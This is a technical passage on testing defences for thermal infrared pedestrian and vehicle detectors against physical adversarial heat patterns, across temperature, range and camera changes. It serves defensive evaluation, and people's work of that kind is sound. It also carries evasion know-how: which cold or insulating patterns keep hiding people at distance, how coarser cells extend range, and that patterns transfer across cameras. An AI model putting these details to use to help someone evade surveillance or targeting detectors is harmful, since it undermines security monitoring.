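Knowledge-guided adversarial training (KGAT) relies on the order of classes from dark to bright, which should change less with the weather than the grey values do. In support, Zhao and colleagues show M³FD images from a clear day, an overcast day and a clear dusk, in which people and cars mostly keep their order. Zhao and colleagues don't report detection results by temperature.

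Two invented cases show how the stability measure responds. On a cool day, people have an average grey value of 150 and cars 120, each with a standard deviation of 20:

$$\phi=\left|1-2\Phi\!\left(-\frac{150-120}{\sqrt{20^2+20^2}}\right)\right|\approx 0.71$$

People are then brighter than cars in about 86% of images. On a hot day, the cars are warmer, and the averages are 125 for people and 120 for cars. The stability drops to 0.14, and people are brighter in only 57% of images.

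KGAT's stability weight barely responds to this difference. For an image containing only these two classes, it would fall from 1.02 to 0.96, so the hot-day image would still count for 94% as much as the cool-day one. The agreement weight, which depends on whether the predicted boxes reproduce the true ranking, becomes much more sensitive on the hot day, when a slightly loose box can substantially change the image's influence on training. If the background has a grey value of 60, the predicted boxes for people must include 33% background before people seem darker than cars on the cool day, but only 8% on the hot day.

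The measure also does not depend on which class is brighter. If people average 90 in even hotter weather and cars remain at 120, the stability is again 0.71, although the order has reversed. A training set with equal numbers of these images and cool-day images would have a combined stability of zero, because the two orders cancel. A set recorded only on cool days would have a stability of 0.71, which does not show that the order reverses in summer. Calculating stability separately for each temperature range would reveal the problem in both sets.

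During training, KGAT compares the predicted boxes with the true ranking in the same image, so a hot-day image contributes its own ranking. Temperature changes therefore do less damage than they would if KGAT imposed one fixed ranking on every image. But KGAT can learn only from rankings that occur in the training set, and it does not check the ranking when the finished detector runs.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that extreme ambient temperatures and hot objects covering large areas can change the grey-value order and reduce KGAT's performance. Their ranking also assumes that stronger radiation gives a higher grey value. Lenhard and colleagues point out that some cameras sharpen or stretch contrast locally, which can make this assumption false even in mild weather.

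Zhao and colleagues suggest that further research could explore giving the detector the ambient temperature as an input. Some existing detectors similarly condition their features on a day-or-night classifier, which Johansen and colleagues say significantly improves accuracy both by day and by night. A thermometer would also be hard for a person in an adversarial coat to influence. Air temperature alone would miss the difference between sun and shade, so measured solar radiation would be a sensible second input.

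### A test that would settle it

The defence studies by Strack, Wei, Zhao and Hu, each with colleagues, do not report training a defence in one temperature range and attacking it in another. The closest result comes from an attack by Zhu and colleagues, whose stickers hid cars from undefended detectors about as well an hour after the engine had stopped as while it was running. This shows that an attack pattern can still work after one change of temperature, but not whether a defence can.

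A defender can divide the images into bins by air temperature, for example below 0 °C, 0–10, 10–20, 20–30 and above 30 °C. They should also record sun, wind and the measured contrast between clothing and background for each bin, because a sunny day at 15 °C may resemble a cloudy one at 25 °C. They should then train one defended detector on images from below 10 °C and another on the same number of images from all bins. To measure what the defence adds, they should also train an ordinary detector on each of the two sets.

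| Measurement in every bin | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| AP without a patch | Loss caused by the weather alone |
| AP with the same materials placed at random | Loss from covering the body |
| AP with a cold pattern and with an insulating one | Protection when these patterns look dark, faint or bright |
| AP with a heated pattern | Protection against added heat, including on warm backgrounds |
| AP after optimising each pattern again for that bin | Protection against an attacker who dresses for the weather |

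For pasted patches, the defender should start from the material's temperature rather than a fixed grey value. A cold pack could start at 24 °C in every temperature bin, insulation should follow the heat balance, and a heated patch should stay a set number of degrees above the coat. The software then has to insert the resulting radiation before gain control. A few physical recordings in the coldest and warmest bins would show how far off the simulated temperatures are.

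The defender should report both clean and attacked AP, because the difference alone can mislead. For example, an attack might lower a detector's AP from 0.90 to 0.75 in winter and from 0.60 to 0.50 in summer. The drop is smaller in summer (0.10 rather than 0.15), which makes the defence look better then, even though the detector performs worse.

Each bin also needs enough people. If a detector finds 80% of them, about 250 independent examples give a margin of five percentage points either way. Neighbouring frames of one volunteer don't count as independent, so physical tests will usually have wider margins.

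Public data can supply part of the test. *LTDv2* (2025), a larger successor to the Aalborg collection, contains more than a million frames from nine months and records temperature, humidity and solar radiation for every clip. The *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge* (2026) uses it to score detectors month by month as well as overall. Adding simulated heat patterns to those clips would give a first comparison across seasons, provided the people appear large enough in the frame for the patterns to be visible. An operator in a hotter climate would still need local recordings, and could start with one cold morning and one hot afternoon.

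## Whether the defence holds at longer ranges

As a person walks away from the camera, they and any heat pattern they wear take up fewer pixels. Eventually the camera can't record the pattern well enough for it to work. But the detector may also start missing people who wear no pattern, so a test that only counts missed people can't show whether the pattern or the distance caused a miss.

### Pixels on the target

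An object of height $H$ at distance $R$ spans

$$n=\frac{f\,H}{p\,R}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length of the lens and $p$ is the spacing of the pixels on the sensor. For the FLIR Tau2, Strack and colleagues give a 13 mm lens and a view of 45 by 37 degrees, but not the pixel spacing. For an image of 640 by 512 pixels, a spacing of 17 micrometres fits, because it gives a view of 45.4 by 37.0 degrees. A person 1.7 metres tall is then $1300/R$ pixels tall, with $R$ in metres.

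The minimum height in the POD and UPPA studies was 120 pixels. This person appears that tall at the 11 metres given earlier, but at about 83 metres with a 100 mm lens, so a distance in metres tells the reader little unless the lens is also specified.

The table shows the same person at increasing distances. UPPA's cold-pack pattern is six cells across and its width is a quarter of the person's height, so each cell's width is 1/24 of that height.

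| Distance, 13 mm lens | Distance, 100 mm lens | Person's height | Pattern's width | One cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 m | 42 m | 240 pixels | 60 pixels | 10 pixels |
| 11 m | 83 m | 120 pixels | 30 pixels | 5 pixels |
| 27 m | 208 m | 48 pixels | 12 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 54 m | 417 m | 24 pixels | 6 pixels | 1 pixel |
| 108 m | 833 m | 12 pixels | 3 pixels | 0.5 pixels |

Software can enlarge a small image before detection, which makes the person taller but doesn't bring back the detail.

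### Blur and air

A pixel that falls half on a cold pack and half on a coat records the average of the two. With the grey values used earlier, 143 for the cool patch and 184 for the coat, it reads about 164. The lens also blurs the image. At a wavelength of 10 micrometres, even a perfect f/1.0 lens spreads a point of heat over a disc about 24 micrometres wide, or 1.4 pixels. Cells one or two pixels wide therefore merge, and a pattern made of them becomes a single, slightly cool area.

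That area still covers the chest, so the attack becomes something like a faint control patch. An attacker can increase the distance at which this happens by using larger cells, apparently with only a modest loss of effectiveness. When Chen and colleagues reduced the grid of their switchable-panel pattern from 8×6 to 6×4 cells, its attack success rate (ASR) in stored images fell by only about seven percentage points. At the same overall size, the coarser pattern's cells can be resolved from at least a third farther away.

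Air multiplies the contrast between pack and coat by $\tau=e^{-kR}$, where $R$ is the range and $k$ describes how strongly the air absorbs and scatters the radiation. If $k$ is 0.2 per kilometre in clear air and 10 in thick fog, then at 50 metres clear air removes 1% of the contrast and fog removes 39%. At 2 kilometres, even clear air removes a third. For a camera watching a fence in good weather, the loss of pixels with distance matters far more than the effect of the air.

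The air weakens the contrast within the heat pattern and the contrast between the person and a wall just behind them by the same factor. If the whole scene is distant, gain control can increase both contrasts again, but it also amplifies the sensor noise.

### Why an attack can seem to improve with distance

Suppose a detector gives a plainly dressed person a confidence score of 0.95 at 5 metres and 0.60 at 40 metres. A heat pattern lowers the score by 0.30 at 5 metres but only by 0.15 at 40 metres, because much of its detail is lost at that distance. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector still finds the person at 5 metres, where the score is 0.65, but misses them at 40 metres, where it is 0.45, even though the pattern's effect on the score has halved.

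Something like this may have happened in the tests of AdvIG, an attack that uses simple cold shapes. In *Adversarial Infrared Geometry*, Tiliwalidi, Hu and colleagues (2024) filmed people wearing the shapes at distances of 2 to 6 metres. The first four columns of results give the attack success rate (ASR) against an undefended YOLOv3. For the last column, the team ran Faster R-CNN on the frames with lines that had fooled YOLOv3.

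| Distance | Lines | Triangle | Ellipse | All three shapes | Lines, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 37.2% | 45.8% | 100.0% | 25.0% | 56.9% |
| 3 m | 44.3% | 33.8% | 100.0% | 18.9% | 39.5% |
| 4 m | 59.7% | 63.9% | 98.3% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| 5 m | 97.7% | 73.5% | 91.7% | 85.6% | 2.4% |
| 6 m | 66.7% | 88.9% | 91.2% | 83.3% | 0.0% |

Of the seven shapes and combinations tested, only the ellipse did worse at 6 metres than at 2. The camera recorded 160 by 120 pixels. If a whole person fitted into the frame at 2 metres, they were at most 160 pixels tall at that distance and at most 53 at 6 metres. With the Tau2 and its 13 mm lens, a person appears 53 pixels tall at about 25 metres, so this "short-range" test may have covered the pixel heights that people have at much longer ranges with that camera.

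Tiliwalidi and colleagues don't report how often YOLOv3 missed people in plain clothing at each distance. The last column is a partial substitute. At 6 metres, Faster R-CNN found every person with lines whom YOLOv3 had missed, so the people were still recognisable. The lines had probably lost much of their effect at that distance, while YOLOv3 performed poorly on the coarse images. But the frames differ from one distance to the next, and RetinaNet, another detector, missed 61.5% of the people with ellipses at 6 metres.

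### The physical tests at known distances

UPPA shows the more intuitive decline. Hu and colleagues filmed the cold packs and tested them against an undefended YOLOv3. The counts below are the smallest that fit the published percentages and the number of images, and the intervals depend on these counts. The table entries for the first three distances are based on the assumption that every image was included.

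| Distance | Images | ASR | Hidden people / people counted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 m | 23 | 100.00% | 23 / 23 | 86–100% |
| 5.6 m | 31 | 100.00% | 31 / 31 | 89–100% |
| 6.0 m | 37 | 100.00% | 37 / 37 | 91–100% |
| 6.6 m | 33 | 96.77% | 30 / 31 | 84–99% |
| 7.2 m | 37 | 96.55% | 28 / 29 | 83–99% |
| 7.8 m | 34 | 87.10% | 27 / 31 | 71–95% |
| 8.4 m | 37 | 85.29% | 29 / 34 | 70–94% |

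The decline is probably real, since all eleven failures came at 6.6 metres or beyond. It is a weak guide to performance at 15 or 30 metres, because the interval at the last distance, 70 to 94%, is consistent with either a gentle or a steep decline. The images also probably aren't fully independent. The study's overall figure of 92.59% doesn't quite match the seven rates in the table, which average about 95%.

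If the inferred counts are right, the attack success rate (ASR) excludes 16 of the 141 images taken at 6.6 metres or farther, perhaps because YOLOv3 would have missed those people anyway. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to lower resolution and blurred thermal contrast. They give the camera's resolution but not its lens, so a defender can't work out how many pixels a person would span at each distance.

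AIP, the single insulating shape, lost more over a shorter distance. In tests by Wei and colleagues, it lost about 17 points between 4 and 6 metres. A person 6 metres from a camera like the Tau2 would still be about 217 pixels tall, so poor resolution is unlikely to be the cause. Each AIP shape is optimised for one image, and the person's size in that image may matter more.

The test of the switchable panel has the best control. With plain clothing, the detector found 98.7% of people between 2 and 8 metres at a threshold of 0.3. The panel's attack success rate was 98.2% at 2 metres and 90.1% at 8. Chen and colleagues don't report the plain-clothing result by distance, but even if every miss came from the quarter of the frames taken at 8 metres, the detector would have missed only about 5% of people there. The panel therefore caused nearly all of the misses at 8 metres.

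Other short-range tests show no consistent trend with distance. *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* reports a slight decline as distance increases and a worst result of 40.8%, but its attack also reached 100% from behind at 7 metres. *Adversarial Infrared Curves* (2023) covers the same 4.8 to 8.4 metres as UPPA and reports 100% at 7.8 metres. *Multi-View Black-Box Physical Attacks on Infrared Pedestrian Detectors Using Adversarial Infrared Grid* (2024) reports an average of 91.86% and a minimum of 49.26% over 72 combinations of distance and angle. Viewing angle and pattern seem to matter at least as much as a few extra metres.

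The smooth insulating shape by Yong and colleagues still hid most people at 25 metres and more, the longest range in these physical tests. A person at 25 metres is 52 pixels tall through the 13 mm lens and 400 through the 100 mm one. The design suits distance with either lens because it is one large shape and its optimiser penalises fine detail in the outline. A defender shouldn't assume that heat patterns stop working at 10 or 20 metres.

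### Surveillance, drones and military ranges

The published tests on people who appear large in the image cover only the near part of a surveillance camera's view. With the 13 mm lens, a person at a fence 50 metres away is 26 pixels tall. A longer lens would bring that person within the tested range of sizes but narrow the view, so the operator would need more cameras or one that turns.

From a drone at a height of 100 metres with the same 13 mm lens, a person half a metre across would span four pixels, and a car 4.5 metres long would span 34. A pattern on the person would show almost no detail, but large shapes on the car's roof could still show some, since a sticker one metre across would span nearly eight pixels.

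At military ranges, heat patterns lose more of their detail. Through a 100 mm lens, a vehicle 7 metres long and 3 metres high is about 21 by 9 pixels at 2 kilometres. Cells 30 centimetres wide disappear at that size, but a net that lowers the contrast of the whole vehicle still works. I therefore expect nets and low-emissivity coatings to be the bigger problem at these ranges, though a 500 mm lens would restore much of the detail. The tests described here provide no physical evidence at such distances, so a military operator can't rely on their attack rates or defence results.

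### The missing test of a defence

The defence results from these studies all come from stored images and don't show how protection changes with distance. For example, Wei and colleagues' adversarial training lowered AIP's attack success rate from 93.6% to 64.6% overall.

AdvIG's defence test gave more encouraging results. Tiliwalidi and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on random lines, triangles and ellipses, then evidently reran the attack search, because it needed far more queries. The attack success rate fell from 93.1% to 21.1% for lines and from 100% to 43.4% for ellipses, while clean accuracy barely changed (90.0%, compared with 90.7%). This supports training on random shapes, at least when the attacker uses the same family of shapes. But the test has the same gap, because the people in its images were all taller than 120 pixels.

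Anyone who has kept the detector's output from such a test can get some early evidence about longer ranges without more filming, by sorting the results by the height of each person's box. If protection already drops as box height falls from 300 to 120 pixels, there is little reason to expect it to hold at 50.

### Scaling the training patches

A physical patch stays the same size relative to the person at any distance, so the training patch should too. A square patch 50 pixels wide covers a third of the height of a person 150 pixels tall, but it completely hides a person 26 pixels tall, and the detector is then trained to find somebody who isn't visible. POD sets its patch sizes at random, regardless of the person's size, which matters little when everyone is large but would cause this problem with distant people.

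A better rule sets the side of the patch to

$$s=\frac{w}{H}\,n$$

where $w$ is the real width of the patch. For a patch 43 centimetres wide on a person 1.7 metres tall, $s$ is 30 pixels when the person is 120 pixels tall and 6 when they are 24. The defender can vary $w$ between, say, 15 and 60 centimetres to cover different designs.

The training images also need small people, so the 120-pixel filter has to go. Real distant people are best, but the defender can make extra examples from close ones:

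1. Paste the patch while the person is still large.
2. Blur the image and shrink it, so that patch and clothing mix as they would in the camera. A person of 240 pixels with a 60-pixel patch, shrunk by a factor of four, becomes a person of 60 pixels with a 15-pixel patch.
3. Add noise. Shrinking by four averages 16 pixels into one, which cuts independent noise to a quarter of its original level and makes the image unrealistically clean.
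4. For long ranges or fog, reduce the contrast by $\tau$ before adding the noise.

Pasting a small, sharp square onto a person who already appears small in the image would be quicker, but the detector could learn to recognise pasting from the square's hard edges.

Chen and colleagues also describe blurring distant targets when they optimise their attack. They describe making these changes stronger for smaller targets, but their printed formula makes them weaker, so its sign is worth checking before reuse.

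### A range test with a control at every distance

The defender should choose distances by the person's height in the image, for example 240, 120, 60, 30 and 15 pixels. With the 13 mm lens, these heights correspond to distances of about 5, 11, 22, 43 and 87 metres. At each distance, the same volunteers walk the same short route in plain clothing, with the attack material placed at random, and with the optimised pattern. The ordinary and defended detectors then process the same recordings, with each detector's threshold fixed so that both have the same false alarm rate.

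| Ordinary detector, plain clothing | Ordinary detector, pattern | Defended detector, pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly found | Mostly missed | Mostly found | The defence works at this distance |
| Mostly found | Mostly missed | Mostly missed | The defence fails |
| Mostly found | Mostly found | Mostly found | The pattern has faded, so the defence remains untested |
| Mostly missed | Mostly missed | Mostly missed | The target is too small or faint to test the pattern |

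The defended detector also needs testing on people in plain clothing at every distance, because a defence could work for people who appear large in the image while making the detector worse at finding those who appear small.

If the pattern becomes less effective at a longer distance, the defender can repeat the test at that distance with a longer lens. The person, weather and air stay the same, so if the pattern starts working again, lost resolution was the main cause. The defender should also optimise the pattern again for distant people, using larger shapes, because an attacker who expects to be seen from far away has no reason to wear a pattern designed for close range.

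The test at each distance should measure recall among everyone in view, with and without the pattern. At an 85% miss rate, about 140 independent examples per distance would narrow the margin of error to roughly six percentage points. If there isn't time to film that many at all five distances, the 60- and 30-pixel tests should come first, because they cover sizes that the 120-pixel filter removed from the POD and FLIR tests.

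## Whether the defence holds on another camera

An operator who replaces a camera often keeps the detector. Even with the same people at the same distance and temperature, the new camera's images can differ from the training images in grey values, noise and detail. This can weaken ordinary detection, the protection against heat patterns, or both.

### What changes in the image

Gain control can make the largest difference between two otherwise similar cameras. In the street scene, where the camera spread 10 to 35 °C over the grey scale, the patch had a value of 143, 41 levels below the coat. A second camera that spreads −20 to 80 °C over the same scale gives the patch a value of 112, only 10 levels below the coat. Switching the first camera to its "black-hot" setting, which shows warm things as dark, makes the patch 41 levels brighter than the coat.

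If a defence sets its training limits in grey levels, the temperature change those limits represent depends on the camera. The 8 levels used to test KGAT correspond to 0.8 °C on the first camera but 3.1 °C on the second, where the patch exceeds the limit only slightly.

The waveband also matters, though gain control hides part of the difference by mapping the lowest and highest radiation in the frame to 0 and 255. The table treats every surface as an ideal emitter and each camera as sensitive to a single wavelength.

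| Scene | Wavelength | Coat | Patch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surfaces from 10 to 35 °C | 4 micrometres (mid-wave) | 161 | 116 | 45 |
| Surfaces from 10 to 35 °C | 10 micrometres (long-wave) | 177 | 135 | 42 |
| The same, with an exhaust at 90 °C | 4 micrometres (mid-wave) | 19 | 14 | 5 |
| The same, with an exhaust at 90 °C | 10 micrometres (long-wave) | 43 | 33 | 10 |

Gain control removes nearly all of the mid-wave camera's advantage in contrast when the exhaust is not in the scene. Adding the exhaust makes the mid-wave camera do worse than the long-wave one, because mid-wave radiation rises so steeply with temperature that the exhaust takes up most of the grey scale. People could therefore appear much fainter in mid-wave images of traffic than in the long-wave street scenes used to train a detector.

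Sensitivity matters less for a patch at close range. Manufacturers state it as the temperature difference that equals the camera's noise. The InfiRay camera that filmed the UPPA cold packs is rated below 0.018 °C. A difference of 4 °C is more than 200 times that, and 80 times the noise of a camera rated at 0.05 °C. But if everything in view falls within a 2 °C range, gain control amplifies the noise along with the scene. Noise of 0.018 °C then amounts to about two grey levels, and 0.05 °C to about six.

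The InfiRay's image is 384 pixels wide, compared with 640 for the FLIR Tau2. With the same field of view, a person 120 pixels tall on the Tau2 would be 72 pixels tall on the InfiRay.

An uncooled sensor also smears moving objects. With a response time of 10 milliseconds and the Tau2's 13 mm lens, a person walking across the view 10 metres away moves about one pixel during the response time, while a car crossing at the same distance at 20 metres per second moves about 15. A cooled camera with a short exposure largely avoids this smearing, so switching between the two types of camera matters more for vehicle detectors than for pedestrian detectors.

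### What an unattacked detector loses

The drone benchmark by Lenhard and colleagues includes a collection called H2, recorded with an InfraTec and a FLIR camera, which allows a more controlled comparison of cameras than two unrelated datasets do. A YOLOv8 detector trained on the InfraTec images lost very little accuracy on the FLIR images. But the researchers also report pronounced shifts between the camera systems, so a detector trained on the FLIR images might not do as well on the InfraTec images.

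The losses between whole datasets can be much larger. On LRDDv3, another drone collection, a detector trained on the same data reached an average precision (AP) of 0.418 at 25% overlap, while detectors trained on the greyscale collections stayed below 0.095. Lenhard and colleagues' use of "greyscale" suggests that LRDDv3 shows heat in false colour. If so, a display setting may explain part of the loss. Transfer from LRDDv3 to the greyscale collections worked considerably better, particularly on H2 and its FLIR images.

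Adaptation can recover some of the loss by making existing labelled images look more like those from the new camera. In the best-documented example here, *Domain-Adaptive Pedestrian Detection in Thermal Images*, Guo, Huynh and Solh trained one network to turn colour photographs into thermal images and another to do the reverse. Two more networks scored how real the results looked, and an image converted to the other type and back had to match the original. The converted photographs kept their labelled boxes, so the researchers could add 122,187 of these photographs to 7,668 real thermal images from the KAIST dataset.

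Adapting the detector with synthetic images lowered the miss rate, averaged over a range of false alarm rates, from 58.26% to 46.30%, and from 44.88% to 31.63% at night. The synthetic images were brighter than real ones, but mostly by a constant factor that ordinary normalisation removes. Some of the improvement may come from having many more labelled people. Adaptation can also fail. An earlier method that Guo and colleagues tested on the same data had a miss rate of 59.98%, slightly higher than that of the detector without adaptation.

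A defender could use the same method to convert images from the old thermal camera into the style of the new one. Two thermal cameras should differ less than a colour camera and a thermal one, but the KAIST result doesn't test this. The defender should add the training patches after converting the clean images, because the conversion network might otherwise blur or remove the patches.

Another approach avoids thermal labels. *Thermal-Det* (2026) trains on synthetic thermal images and unlabelled pairs of colour and thermal images, then tests the detector on seven infrared datasets. The results support using synthetic data where labels are scarce, but on one dataset, MFAD, AP was only 0.100. The test changes the scenes as well as the cameras, so it can't show how much a camera change alone would reduce accuracy.

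### How well an attack transfers

A defence transfers between cameras if a detector defended with one camera's images still resists attacks in another's. There is far more evidence on whether attacks transfer, meaning that a pattern made with one camera's images still hides people in another's. Neither kind of transfer implies the other.

Hu and colleagues optimised UPPA patterns on FLIR v1_3 and pasted them into images from four other datasets. They report an average attack success rate of 51.75%, compared with 36.12% for HCB, the attack that uses warming and cooling pastes. The UPPA average covers only YOLOv3 and includes the 62.42% on FLIR v1_3 itself. The average across the other four datasets is 49.08%.

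The full results vary much more. The last row gives the average with a new pattern optimised for each dataset. All figures are attack success rates (ASR) in per cent.

| Detector | FLIR v1_3 (source) | FLIR v2 | LLVIP | MFNet | M³FD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOF | 86.45 | 65.99 | 36.63 | 95.83 | 43.88 |
| YOLOv3 | 62.42 | 43.64 | 41.41 | 77.01 | 34.27 |
| RetinaNet | 44.30 | 42.26 | 44.54 | 59.42 | 17.52 |
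| YOLOX | 42.14 | 75.31 | 94.29 | 83.97 | 73.15 |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.91 | 87.31 | 86.17 | 94.92 | 74.80 |
| Mask R-CNN | 85.05 | 82.68 | 85.85 | 90.32 | 76.15 |
| Libra R-CNN | 75.00 | 74.45 | 76.42 | 79.76 | 53.64 |
| Deformable DETR | 23.24 | 19.51 | 70.83 | 60.82 | 34.12 |
| DETR | 20.20 | 26.62 | 57.26 | 34.92 | 9.17 |
| Average, pattern from FLIR v1_3 | 58.75 | 57.53 | 65.93 | 75.22 | 46.30 |
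| Average, new pattern per dataset | 58.75 | 63.44 | 72.12 | 77.90 | 52.59 |

The LLVIP figures for YOLOF and YOLOX are probably swapped, because the totals that fit the published rates are reversed between the new-pattern and transfer results. With new patterns, the rates fit 34 hidden people out of 35 for YOLOF and 54 out of 101 for YOLOX. The transfer rates fit 37 out of 101 for YOLOF and 33 out of 35 for YOLOX. A swap would not affect the dataset averages.

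The old patterns were only slightly less effective on the four new datasets, where they hid 61.2% of people on average, compared with 66.5% for patterns optimised on each dataset. An attacker therefore doesn't need images from the defender's camera to make a useful pattern, at least when they can query the detector itself.

The datasets differed in more than the camera. Hu and colleagues chose FLIR v2 to test another sensor, LLVIP for night scenes, MFNet for complex backgrounds and people of varied size, and M³FD for varied weather. They attribute the low rates on M³FD to its weather and recording conditions, but the table doesn't isolate the effects of these conditions from the camera's.

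The pasted patterns also had a grey value of 0 in every dataset, whereas a real cold pack would have a different value on each camera. The pattern still hid most people in the physical test with the InfiRay, which includes this effect.

The high rate on MFNet may be due more to the detectors than to the pattern. Hu and colleagues think the pattern exploits heat cues that all the datasets share. But they trained every detector on FLIR v1_3 alone, so the detectors may have been less confident about the people in MFNet even without the pattern. Running a random-placement control on each dataset would help to distinguish between these explanations.

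### Whether KGAT's gains transfer

Zhao and colleagues say they chose M³FD, FLIR-ADAS and KAIST to check that KGAT generalises across infrared imaging devices. Adding KGAT to SALC, the adversarial training method it builds on, raised the average score over clean, attacked and corrupted images by 3.0 to 8.3 points for all four main detectors on all three datasets. This is good evidence that KGAT can help when a defender trains on images from their own camera.

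Zhao and colleagues appear to have trained a separate KGAT detector for each dataset, so their results are not evidence that a trained detector will work on another camera. They describe separate training and test images for KAIST, and they attribute the smaller gain on KAIST to the few classes in its training data. The datasets also have different labels, with 15 classes in FLIR-ADAS and six in M³FD. They don't describe training a detector on one dataset and attacking it on another.

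KGAT's heat ranking does give some reason to hope for transfer. With the camera's part written out, the model behind it gives the grey value at a point $u$ as

$$g(u)=F\left(\int S(\lambda)\,L(\lambda,u)\,d\lambda\right)+\delta(u)$$

where $L$ is the radiation arriving at wavelength $\lambda$, $S$ is the camera's sensitivity at that wavelength, $F$ covers the rest of the imaging and processing, and $\delta$ is an error. A camera with a different gain setting has a different $F$. As long as $F$ still rises with radiation, it keeps the order of any two individual points.

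The order of class averages is less likely to hold on another camera. Suppose half of a bus has a radiation level of 10 and the other half 90, while a person has a uniform level of 45. The bus averages 50, so it is brighter than the person. On a camera that saturates at 60, the hot half reads 60, so the bus's average drops to 35 and the person becomes brighter. A different waveband can also change the order, because $S$ changes and materials emit differently at different wavelengths. The model also leaves out reflected radiation, which matters for bare metal and low-emissivity film.

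A first transfer test could use existing recordings. Zhao and colleagues have published their code, so a defender could train SALC with and without KGAT on M³FD, then attack both detectors on the people and cars in FLIR-ADAS. If KGAT's advantage disappears, its gains depend on the training dataset.

### What the CVC-14 result adds

The evaluation of POD, a random-patch defence, comes closer to a transfer test. Strack and colleagues probably trained their detectors only on FLIR images, so the large gain against AIP on CVC-14 images is evidence that random-patch protection can carry over to another dataset.

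It is unclear whether the defence also worked on a different camera. The FLIR images come from a Tau2 in "T-linear" mode, in which the raw output rises in proportion to temperature. Strack and colleagues don't name the CVC-14 camera or its settings, and the Tau2 is common enough that it could be the same model. The undefended detector also did well on the clean images, so a camera that noticeably lowers clean accuracy would be a harder test.

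The KGAT and POD tests use street scenes and report no results for a cooled mid-wave camera, so they do not establish whether the defence works with one or for military target recognition. The protection they measured may not apply to small, distant vehicles against a hot background in gain-controlled images. Operators of such systems would have to test the defence on their own imagery, starting with vehicles that carry no pattern.

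### Training on one camera and attacking on another

The most informative test is to film the same people with the old and new cameras at once. The defender mounts the cameras side by side and saves the raw data from before gain control. Volunteers repeat the walks from the range test in plain, control and optimised clothing. Weather, clothing and pose are then the same in both recordings, which is never the case when comparing two public datasets.

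The defender trains an ordinary and a defended detector on images from the old camera, and another such pair on the same number of images from the new one. All four detectors process the new camera's recordings at the same false alarm rate. The protection that transfers is

$$G_{\text{old}\to\text{new}}=r^{\text{def}}_{\text{old}\to\text{new}}-r^{\text{ord}}_{\text{old}\to\text{new}}$$

where $r$ is the recall under attack of the defended or ordinary detector trained on the old camera. The matching figure for the two detectors trained on the new camera, $G_{\text{new}\to\text{new}}$, shows how much protection was available. If the old pair reaches recalls of 60% and 40% and the new pair 85% and 50%, the gains are 20 and 35 points, so a little over half of the protection has transferred.

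The defender should then optimise the pattern again for each detector, using images from the new camera, because a re-optimised pattern may succeed where the old one fails.

Because both cameras film the same people, the test can detect a real difference with fewer volunteers. The defender counts the people the detector finds on only one camera. If it finds 30 people only on the old camera and 10 only on the new one, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 450 tests, provided the 40 people are independent examples.

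If the defence performs worse on the new camera, the raw data help to find the cause. The defender can process the new camera's data with the old camera's gain settings, or shrink the old camera's images to the new resolution, and then run the detectors again.

| Result on the new camera | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Recall falls even in plain clothing | The detector doesn't suit the new images | Adapt or retrain it, then test the defence again |
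| Recall holds in plain clothing, but much of the protection is lost | The defence depends on the old images | Retrain with patches on images from the new camera |
| The old gain settings restore recall | Gain control | Keep those settings, or train with several |
| Shrunken images from the old camera show the same loss | Resolution | Change the lens, or train on smaller people |
| Recall holds, even against newly optimised patterns | None found | Keep the detector |

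Some camera changes don't require retraining the detector. If the new camera shows warm things as dark, the software can invert the image before detection. A defender who expects different gain settings can prepare for them during training by inserting the patch into each raw image and then processing the image with several randomly chosen temperature ranges. This requires no new recordings or labels.

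Long-wave images don't contain the reflected sunlight that a mid-wave camera records in daylight, so a defender who changes waveband should plan to retrain with real images from the new band and attack the detector again before relying on it. A firmware update can also change gain control or sharpening on the same camera, so it is worth keeping a short set of raw attack recordings to run through the new firmware's processing. If the manufacturer doesn't allow this, the defender can film a few new attacks with the updated camera.
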